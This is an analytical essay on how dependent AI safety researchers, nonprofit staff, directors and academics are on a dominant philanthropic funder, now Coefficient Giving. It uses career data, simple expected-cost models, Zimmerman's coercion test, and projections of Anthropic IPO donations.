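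*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, reports a similar result from 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80% were still in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, and 11% had done another fellowship afterwards. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety and calls the results directional. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make the 80% figure too high.

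Researchers often need funding again after a first fellowship. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, about three quarters of the 43 respondents from older cohorts had received further funding since the programme, compared with a quarter of the 63 from the four newest. The older group had had more time to apply, successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the results don't show who the funders were. Still, they suggest that a new researcher should expect to ask for money again within a few years, which gives her a reason to stay on good terms with funders.

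She also depends on what senior researchers say about her. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. AI safety organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they wanted recruits who needed little help. They relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague.

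The field is so small that a researcher's reputation with a funder for being difficult could reach employers the funder doesn't pay. No evidence shows that anyone has used references to punish criticism of Coefficient, but a beginner can't rule it out.

On the other hand, a beginner may have less to lose by leaving AI safety altogether. The penalty that Hill and colleagues found for moving far from one's earlier research should be small for someone who has done hardly any research. Kidd thought a junior software engineer at a leading AI company could expect about $350,000 a year, and most software firms wouldn't care what an applicant had written about a foundation. This option may get worse, though, as the organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years because AI will take over more of it.

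A job outside the field also protects people from a funder's pressure only if they would be happy to take it. Suppose two beginners each have a grant worth 100 to them and a firm offer from a software company. One mainly wants interesting, well-paid work and values the job at 80. The other believes AI could kill everyone and values the job at only 30, because she couldn't do anything there to prevent that. The funder's demands could reduce the grant's value by up to 20 for the first and up to 70 for the second before either would prefer the software job.

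So a funder has the most power over the beginners who care most about AI safety. If other beginners leave when they dislike the funder's demands, the field will also fill up with people who tolerate those demands.

### Staff of a grant-funded nonprofit

An employee of a nonprofit is partly protected when a funder withdraws, because the funder pays the organisation, which can lose some funding without laying everyone off. Fortune (2026) reports that about 30% of American nonprofits surveyed had cut staff since January 2025, most of them by more than 10%. The survey covered nonprofits in general, but an AI safety group that lost a funder supplying most of its budget would probably have to cut a much larger share of its staff.

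Technical staff could often earn more elsewhere. Kidd estimated that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, paid research scientists $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought it might have raised salaries recently. Moving to an AI company could double a researcher's pay. He also estimated that hiring at the top companies takes three to six months, so a researcher making the move would need savings or some notice.

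Policy staff have fewer job options. The governance employers that MATS interviewed wanted direct government experience most, and many technically strong candidates lacked it. An analyst without it may need to spend a year or two in a government job before other employers want to hire her.

Even an engineer with three job offers may keep quiet for the sake of her colleagues. If she publicly attacks the donor and the organisation loses its grant, she has other jobs to go to, but the office manager and the policy analysts may not. She could avoid most of that risk by resigning first, but then she would have to give up her job to publish an article.

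### Directors answer for other people's salaries

The head of a nonprofit usually knows the funders personally and could find another senior job fairly easily. If she had only her own prospects to consider, she would probably speak more freely than any of her employees, but she also has to think about their pay.

Let q be the chance that a public criticism costs the organisation its grant, L the director's own loss if that happens, n the number of staff, and S the average loss to each of them. Let w be how much she cares about an employee's loss compared with an equal loss of her own. Her expected cost of speaking is then

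q × (L + w × n × S).

Suppose she has good alternatives, so L is 20, and each of her 30 staff would lose 50. If she cares a tenth as much about each of them as about herself, the total loss she weighs is 20 + 0.1 × 30 × 50 = 170. At a 5% chance of losing the grant, her expected loss from speaking is 8.5, compared with 1 if she had no staff.

In the earlier example, a researcher with poor alternatives stood to lose 65. The director stands to lose more than that whenever w is above 0.03, so even a director who isn't especially kind can have less freedom to speak than a junior researcher.

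If her staff are engineers who can easily find other jobs, each might lose only 10, and the total would fall to 50, which is less than the junior researcher's loss. A director may also be less likely to lose the grant, since a funder loses more by dropping an established team than by turning down an individual. A promise to pay a final year of salaries would help directors most, because it would reduce every staff member's loss.

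Some evidence suggests that directors do think this way. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* covers accusations from OpenAI and White House AI adviser David Sacks. Many of the nonprofit leaders contacted for the article would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fearing Retaliation, Loss of Funding, Many Nonprofits Stay Quiet on Trump* (2025) reports a survey of 340 communications staff at nonprofits and foundations, 63% of whom feared that their advocacy would bring government retaliation or cost them funding.

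Both cases make it easier to believe that a director would hold back from criticising the donor who pays most of her staff. But neither involves pressure from a philanthropist, and people can be afraid and still speak.

Some directors criticise funders anyway. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, later said publicly that grantmakers had helped make mechanistic interpretability too popular. Habryka criticised Good Ventures much more harshly, but he was responding to cuts that already seemed to cover his part of the community, so he may have had less to lose. Both men are also unusually prominent.

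### Does tenure change what people study?

If job security frees academics from funders' tastes, their research should change after tenure. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. It compared each person's papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after, and grouped the papers into topics by the sources they shared.

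About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one. Almost all kept working on at least one old topic. Their papers also became more novel, meaning they combined earlier research in more unusual ways, but a smaller share were among the most cited 5% in their field.

This fits the idea that security lets people take more risks, but doesn't prove it. Publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure, then levelled off or fell. Graduates of similar PhD programmes who went to Europe or to American government laboratories showed no such break. But novelty rose without a sharp break, and Tripodi and colleagues describe the link with tenure as a correlation. People take up new topics at every stage of a career, so the two-thirds figure would mean more alongside the same figure for researchers without tenure.

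The finding that almost nobody abandons all their old topics is more useful here. A researcher who spends six years on topics a funder likes and then gets tenure will probably keep working on at least one of them. By then she may have students, software and a reputation in that area, and she may sincerely think it is the most important one. Early funder pressure can therefore affect her research long after she stops needing the money.

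Among the roughly 5,000 newly tenured academics who started a new topic, papers on that topic were more likely to be highly cited than the papers they wrote after tenure on their old topics. These academics chose their own new directions, which may be why they did better than the pivot penalty would suggest.

Tenure doesn't protect a professor's students and postdocs, some of whom lost their jobs when NIH payments came late. An AI professor with ten students funded by Coefficient therefore has some of a director's worries, while a theorist who works alone has almost none. The study also didn't look at whether people became more willing to criticise their funders.

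A well-known researcher who has left an AI company has no tenure but probably has job offers. Those offers won't protect any staff she hires.

### The five positions compared

Cells marked E rest mainly on evidence from AI safety or from research elsewhere, and cells marked J on judgement.

| Position | Likely next-best option | Time to reach it | Cost of offending the main funder | Who else would suffer |
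|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student or training fellow | Another fellowship or a return to a degree (E) | Two to five months for a fellowship (E) | Low, because mentors choose the fellows (J) | Hardly anyone (J) |
| Researcher seeking a first post | Another grant or fellowship, or a job outside the field (E) | About a month for an answer on a small grant (E) | High for someone set on AI safety, otherwise low (J) | Hardly anyone (J) |
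| Employee of a grant-funded nonprofit | An AI company for engineers, another nonprofit or government for policy staff (J) | Three to six months at a top company (E), perhaps longer for policy staff (J) | Moderate, because the organisation stands in between (J) | Colleagues (J) |
| Head of such a nonprofit | A senior job at a company, funder or other nonprofit (J) | A few months (J) | Small for her, possibly fatal for the organisation (J) | All the staff, especially those in policy and administration (J) |
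| Tenured professor or well-known former company researcher | The professor's existing salary (E), or a company job (E) | None for the professor (E), weeks or months for the other (J) | Lost assistants and computing power (J) | Students and postdocs (E) |

The column on the consequences of offending the funder is based entirely on judgement. The data on where people go next and how long it takes them are much better than the data on what happens to people who offend a funder.

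### Can a verdict on senior researchers cover the whole field?

Funder pressure is probably not serious for people who would simply leave, as researchers like Irving would. That group probably includes the people in the last row of the table and many experienced engineers. It is much less likely to include policy analysts, or beginners who badly want to stay in the field. Some senior people may also be exposed, since directors could leave easily but their staff might not be able to.

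The field also has many newcomers. Kidd cited an estimate that it grows by about 25% a year. At that rate, about 49% of the people in it (1 − 1/1.25³) would have joined in the past three years even if nobody ever left. Some arrived after long careers, and about 15% of MATS fellows already have PhDs, but many are beginners. Applications to MATS are growing by 40–70% a year, much faster than the field, so competition for first jobs is probably getting tougher, which gives funders more power over beginners even if the funders do nothing differently.

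Senior people have a disproportionate influence on research topics, because they decide what their teams work on and most technical organisations want recruits who can quickly carry out an existing research plan. If the people who set those plans are free of pressure, much of their juniors' work will be too. This doesn't apply to public criticism, because a professor who speaks freely can't make up for what an analyst knows but is afraid to publish.

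Asking senior researchers about their own experience would also miss everyone who left early. Some junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant left the NIH system. If AI safety loses people in the same way, and the people who leave are those who most disliked fitting in with funders, the senior researchers who remain could truthfully say they had never felt much pressure.

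## When the funder has shaped the alternatives, and what the whole field gains or loses

A dominant funder can affect a researcher's alternatives as well as her grant. If the funder helped make those alternatives poor, it deserves little credit for offering something better.

The philosopher David Zimmerman made this point with an islander who has nothing to live on. An employer offers him a job that pays just enough to keep him alive. The job is better than starving, so it looks like an ordinary offer, though a mean one. But the man could do better on the mainland, and the employer has been stopping anyone from building boats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman would compare the job with what the man would face without this interference, and would call the offer coercive if the job is worse.

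Suppose starving is worth 0 to the islander, the job 20 and life on the mainland 60. The job leaves him 20 better off if we leave the boats out of the comparison, and 40 worse off if we include them.

The usual reply is that the employer coerces the man by stopping the boats, not by offering him the job. The encyclopedia suggests that the disagreement may be mostly about words, but a small change to the example supports the reply. If the employer raised the pay until the job was worth 65, the offer would pass Zimmerman's test, but the man still couldn't leave, and the employer would still be wronging him by stopping the boats. In the same way, paying researchers very well wouldn't excuse a foundation for making sure that nobody else could fund them.

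Zimmerman's baseline is still useful for deciding how much credit the employer deserves, even if it misidentifies the wrong. It also allows for employers who did nothing to cause the man's poverty. Zimmerman thought they might be exploiting him by offering so little, but not coercing him.

### Did Open Philanthropy discourage rival funders?

Oliver Habryka's complaint about Open Philanthropy is the closest parallel in AI safety to the story of the boats. It concerns two schemes he worked on: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, and Lightspeed Grants, which he designed so that more donors could join Tallinn.

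Habryka said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on both schemes. He had gathered this mostly from casual conversations with its staff and people close to them. When he last applied for money, he got the strong impression they thought the schemes were a waste of time. After six months of delays, they told him they would fund only his organisation's work on LessWrong. He stopped working on Lightspeed largely for that reason.

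Moskovitz didn't dispute this account, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time and energy recently lost. FTX's arrival had made him feel the field was getting a wider range of donors, and after FTX collapsed he became fixated on the problem again.

Another participant objected that Tallinn already wanted to give large sums, so it was natural for him to pay for these schemes himself, which would make him a truly independent donor. If Open Philanthropy had paid, the participant argued, the schemes might have become another way of distributing its money, unless it had given them an endowment it couldn't take back. Habryka answered that he had asked only for development and running costs, and that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors beyond Tallinn. But he agreed that rejecting his request was "not a crazy decision".

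The refusal is much easier to defend than the discouragement. Open Philanthropy had no obvious duty to pay for a rival, and its refusal left Habryka free to ask others. Habryka could also ignore a stranger who called Lightspeed a waste of time, but ignoring an organisation that paid for part of his work might put his other grants at risk.

Even so, this falls far short of cutting researchers off from other funding. Open Philanthropy's staff may honestly have thought the schemes were a poor use of his time. There is no public evidence that they told donors to stay away or forbade grantees to take other money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is still making grants, and Habryka's newer platform lists Moskovitz himself as a provisional funder.

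The effect on most researchers was probably small too. In the earlier example, a researcher had a 25% chance of another position and the funder could demand up to 65. If Lightspeed had raised her chance to 30%, that maximum would have fallen only to 62. Someone Good Ventures had decided not to fund would have lost much more, because Lightspeed might have been their best option.

### Failing to create alternatives

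A funder can also leave researchers dependent by not paying for fundraising. Ozzie Gooen pointed out in the same 2024 discussion that effective altruist funders usually pay a project roughly what it costs to run. A growing business might spend 20–60% of its budget on sales and marketing, while a nonprofit that gets $200,000 for $200,000 of work has nothing left for finding new donors. Berger had just told grantees' fields to diversify their funding, but that is hard to do without a budget for it.

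The most direct remedy would be for Moskovitz to endow a separate grantmaker and give up control of it. He once proposed this, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever it funded. His experience suggests the team was right. Many people in San Francisco blamed him for a controversial district attorney because he had funded a group for unrelated work, years before it supported the man.

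A donor's wish to protect his reputation is a weak reason for keeping a whole field dependent on him. But Zimmerman's test covers only preventing other people from giving, which is very different from declining to give away control of one's own money.

Coefficient says it wants other funders to join it. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes Berger as seeing "a great deal of room for other organizations" and reports that he does not expect Coefficient to have an overwhelmingly dominant role. In a conversation published by Stanford's centre for research on philanthropy (PACS), Cari Tuna said that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025.

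The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health, so this money may do little for an AI safety researcher who has fallen out with Coefficient. A donor who follows Coefficient's advice also adds money without adding a second opinion. Habryka anticipated this problem in 2024, when he suggested that if Open Philanthropy ever attracted another donor giving more than about $200 million, some of its staff should leave and serve that donor separately. Otherwise, he thought, they would keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind when they spent someone else's money.

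Coefficient has created alternatives as well. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that the infrastructure around groups like Redwood Research clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that regulators could later hire the people it trains. He isn't a neutral judge, but many of the jobs a researcher might take after leaving one Coefficient grantee are at another.

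A world without Coefficient is a poor baseline for judging whether Coefficient mistreats researchers, because it removes the jobs Coefficient funds along with any discouragement. Zimmerman instead compares the present field with one in which Coefficient spent the same money but never discouraged anyone from starting a rival. This baseline still includes ordinary competition. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, for example, may have made it harder for the UK's AI Security Institute to keep its staff, but researchers aren't trapped when one employer outbids another.

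### Donors with shares in AI companies

Alternatives that look separate can also share the same funders. The three investors named in the title of the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* were early backers of Anthropic and together paid for a large part of the AI safety field. One participant argued that famous AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have backed Anthropic anyway. If so, these donors did little to bring the company into existence, but they still acquired a reason to want its value to rise.

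That reason is now weaker for Moskovitz and Tuna. Pollard reports that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, although their spokesperson didn't name the nonprofit. The transfer matters for judging their motives, but it does less for grantees' security, because if the nonprofit has kept the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's share price.

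People also move between these institutions. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Bak-Coleman has mapped many such ties around the evaluators who want to inspect AI companies. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and worked at two research groups with effective altruist funding. In the simplified version of the map, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between all three.

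Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors have transferred their shares and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. But a line on a map doesn't show how strong a tie is. Hedley's career may even make him harder for funders to pressure, because someone who has worked for an AI company, a philanthropic adviser and a research centre probably has good alternatives. Those moves protect him from any one employer, but they also make outsiders doubt that he is independent of the whole group.

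Williams (2026) goes further in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI systems take over the future, and he wants humanists to lead instead. Even if effective altruists sold all their shares in AI companies, the second complaint would remain, because people can sincerely believe that AI systems should inherit the future without owning any stock. A funder who believes this could still shape the field by selecting people who agree.

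The first complaint is about incentives, and the record is mixed. Donors who own Anthropic shares might avoid groups that campaign for limits, because a law that stopped companies from building more powerful AI would probably cost shareholders a lot of money. Critics accuse Open Philanthropy's circle of preferring to work with the companies. But Tallinn, one of Anthropic's early investors, has funded groups that try to mobilise the public to restrict AI development. His example shows that owning shares doesn't determine what a donor will fund, but it is much weaker evidence about the thousands of new donors whose wealth comes from working at these companies.

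### The $40 billion forecast and Anthropic's listing

Berger told Smith that AI fortunes could add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure is based on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors paid out 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion.

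Both assumptions could fail. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, written by a consultancy, expects AI donors to behave like earlier rich donors and pay out closer to the legal minimum, which is roughly 5% a year for American private foundations. At 5%, the total would be $18.5 billion a year. Nobody knows how much of that would go to AI safety. If it got 2%, that would be $740 million a year at the faster rate and $370 million at the slower one. The four largest funders after Coefficient together expected to spend about $740 million on AI safety in 2026.

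Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so half of the forecast's main condition has come true. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out where the money would come from. Here are the amounts at the closing price on 23 November, with the second and third rows converted from the prices she gives:

| Source | Approximate value | When charities might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
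| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly after spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Undecided, with most shares locked up for as long as a year |

Very little of this is available to a researcher who needs another funder today. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. The founders' pledge isn't legally binding, and Anthropic's filing describes it as "voluntary" and "revocable".

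The amounts are also unstable. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Over those days the estimated value of the first two rows fell from $156 billion to $144 billion. That $12 billion drop is about seven times what the five largest AI safety funders expected to spend in all of 2026.

The three sources would help researchers in very different ways. The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic, so a group that evaluates Anthropic would have a more direct conflict of interest taking its money than taking Coefficient's. The employees are more promising, because about half of the company's 5,300 staff take part in its donation scheme, and a couple of thousand people are unlikely to share all of Moskovitz's dislikes. Wild Animal Initiative, which works in one of the areas Good Ventures dropped, told Pollard that it expects quite a bit of new support for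 animal advocacy and has already met a few Anthropic employees. AI safety researchers with unpopular topics might find donors in the same way.

Whether the new money means more people choose the grants depends on whose advice the employees take. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and, with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation" and said he had basically no idea how much these donors would give through it. If most of them do give through it, a few dozen people will still choose the grants, even with thousands of donors in the field.

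A flood of money could help researchers even then. According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Ransohoff warned in an essay that money would arrive faster than anyone could absorb it. Funders would then have to compete for good researchers. In the earlier example, a researcher who was certain to get the other position could refuse any demand that would leave her worse off by more than 20.

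### When donors' fortunes fall together

TNW argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI will come to rise and fall with AI companies' share prices. This applies more to future funding than to current funding, most of which comes from a Facebook fortune. It raises the question of how much protection a second funder gives if both funders are rich for the same reason.

Let c be the chance that a funder makes deep cuts in a given year, and let r be the correlation between the two funders' decisions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always cut together. With the same c for both,

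chance that both cut = c² + r × c × (1 − c).

If each of the two funders has a 20% chance of cutting, both cut in 4% of years when the correlation r between their cuts is 0, in 12% when r is 0.5, and in 20% when r is 1. In the last case, the second funder gives no protection against a crash.

The true correlation is unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so one company's employees might grow richer when the other's grow poorer, but a collapse in confidence in AI would hurt both. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic's shares fell, which suggests that donors who hold other technology shares don't always lose money when Anthropic's donors do. But one day is very weak evidence, and the FTX collapse showed how two major funders can pull back at once.

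A serious AI accident could also destroy the companies' value, and money for studying such accidents might then disappear just as governments began asking for help. But if AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to spend when the danger is greater. A donor worried mainly about rapid progress could therefore reasonably hold AI shares, provided she can sell them in time. One donor in the discussion about Anthropic's early investors admitted that timing was a big constraint, because shares in private companies are hard to sell and his plan to invest first and give later works badly if powerful AI arrives soon.

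Donors' reliance on the same source of wealth is less of a problem for a researcher who has only annoyed one of them. If Coefficient drops her in a good year for AI shares, a group of Anthropic employees can afford to replace its funding, and the prospect of their help limits what Coefficient can demand. Her position is much worse if her work threatens the value of the shares. Suppose she concludes that AI companies should pay for the damage their products cause, and that this would take half their profits. Every donor with AI shares then has the same reason to dislike her work, even in a year when all of them are rich. One donor whose money comes from outside the AI industry, as much of METR's funding seems to, would help her more than several new donors from within it.

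### More criticism, or a larger share of it?

All of this concerns what one researcher could do. For the field as a whole, the comparison has to include people who would never have become AI safety researchers without the funder. In this invented example, "critical" papers are those that criticise AI companies or their funders:

| | Funder without pressure | Funder with pressure | No funder |
|---|---|---|---|
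| All papers | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Critical papers | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Critical share | 10% | 6% | 10% |

Compared with a field it never entered, the funder has doubled the number of critical papers but reduced their share of what the field publishes. The funder's defenders can accurately cite the number, and its critics can accurately cite the share.

The number of critical papers matters more to someone who wants to uncover problems. If each critical paper has a 20% chance of exposing a particular dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one will expose it is 49% with the three papers written without the funder, 74% with the six written under its pressure, and 89% with the ten that would be written if it funded the field without pressure. The field is therefore better at finding flaws with the funder than without it, but the pressure still makes it more likely to miss them.

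The share of critical papers matters more to someone who judges expert opinion from a small sample. A legislator who reads five papers at random has a 27% chance of finding at least one critical paper in the field with pressured funding, and a 43% chance in the field with no funder. She is therefore more likely to conclude that the experts have no complaints in the funded field, although it has twice as many complaints. A good literature search would prevent this mistake, but busy people don't always do one.

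Testing whether the funder is applying pressure requires comparing 6 critical papers with the 10 that the same money would have produced without pressure, and neither measure does this. The critical share could also fall without anybody being silenced. If a funder paid for 70 extra papers of pure mathematics, the share would drop from 10% to 3%.

The two measures also set very different standards. Pressure from this funder would have to suppress more than 70% of criticism before fewer than three critical papers were left, so a funder can behave very badly and still pass a test based on the number of papers. If the test is the share of papers that are critical, the funder fails as soon as it suppresses one. Anyone deciding whether the funder should leave the field should look mainly at the numbers, including the 67 other papers that would be lost. If the question is how the funder should behave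 while it stays, the comparison with a field without a funder should be ignored, and the aim should be to recover the four missing critical papers.

The most doubtful figure in the table is the 30 papers that would appear without the funder. If other donors would have funded 60 papers, with the same 10% critical, there would be six critical papers with or without the funder, and its advantage in numbers would disappear. Spending is a crude guide to how many papers would appear without it. Coefficient's four largest rivals supplied about 24% of the five funders' total in 2025 and expect to supply about 42% in 2026. If the number of papers were proportional to spending, the field without Coefficient would produce about 24 papers for every 100 produced with it in 2025, and about 42 in 2026, even if no one tried to replace its grants.

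A funder that discouraged rivals would also have pushed this figure down. Suppose other donors would have paid for 50 papers if they had not been discouraged, but now pay for only 30. Comparing the funder with the 30 would give it credit for filling a gap it had helped to create, just as the island's employer might claim credit for saving a man from starvation. Zimmerman's baseline is the 50 papers, five of them critical, which makes the funder's six critical papers look much less impressive.

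Totals can also hide changes in what is being criticised. Without pressure, six of the field's ten critical papers might have been about AI companies and four about the donor's own investments. If pressure removed only those four, the field would still criticise the companies just as much, but it would publish no criticism of the donor's investments.
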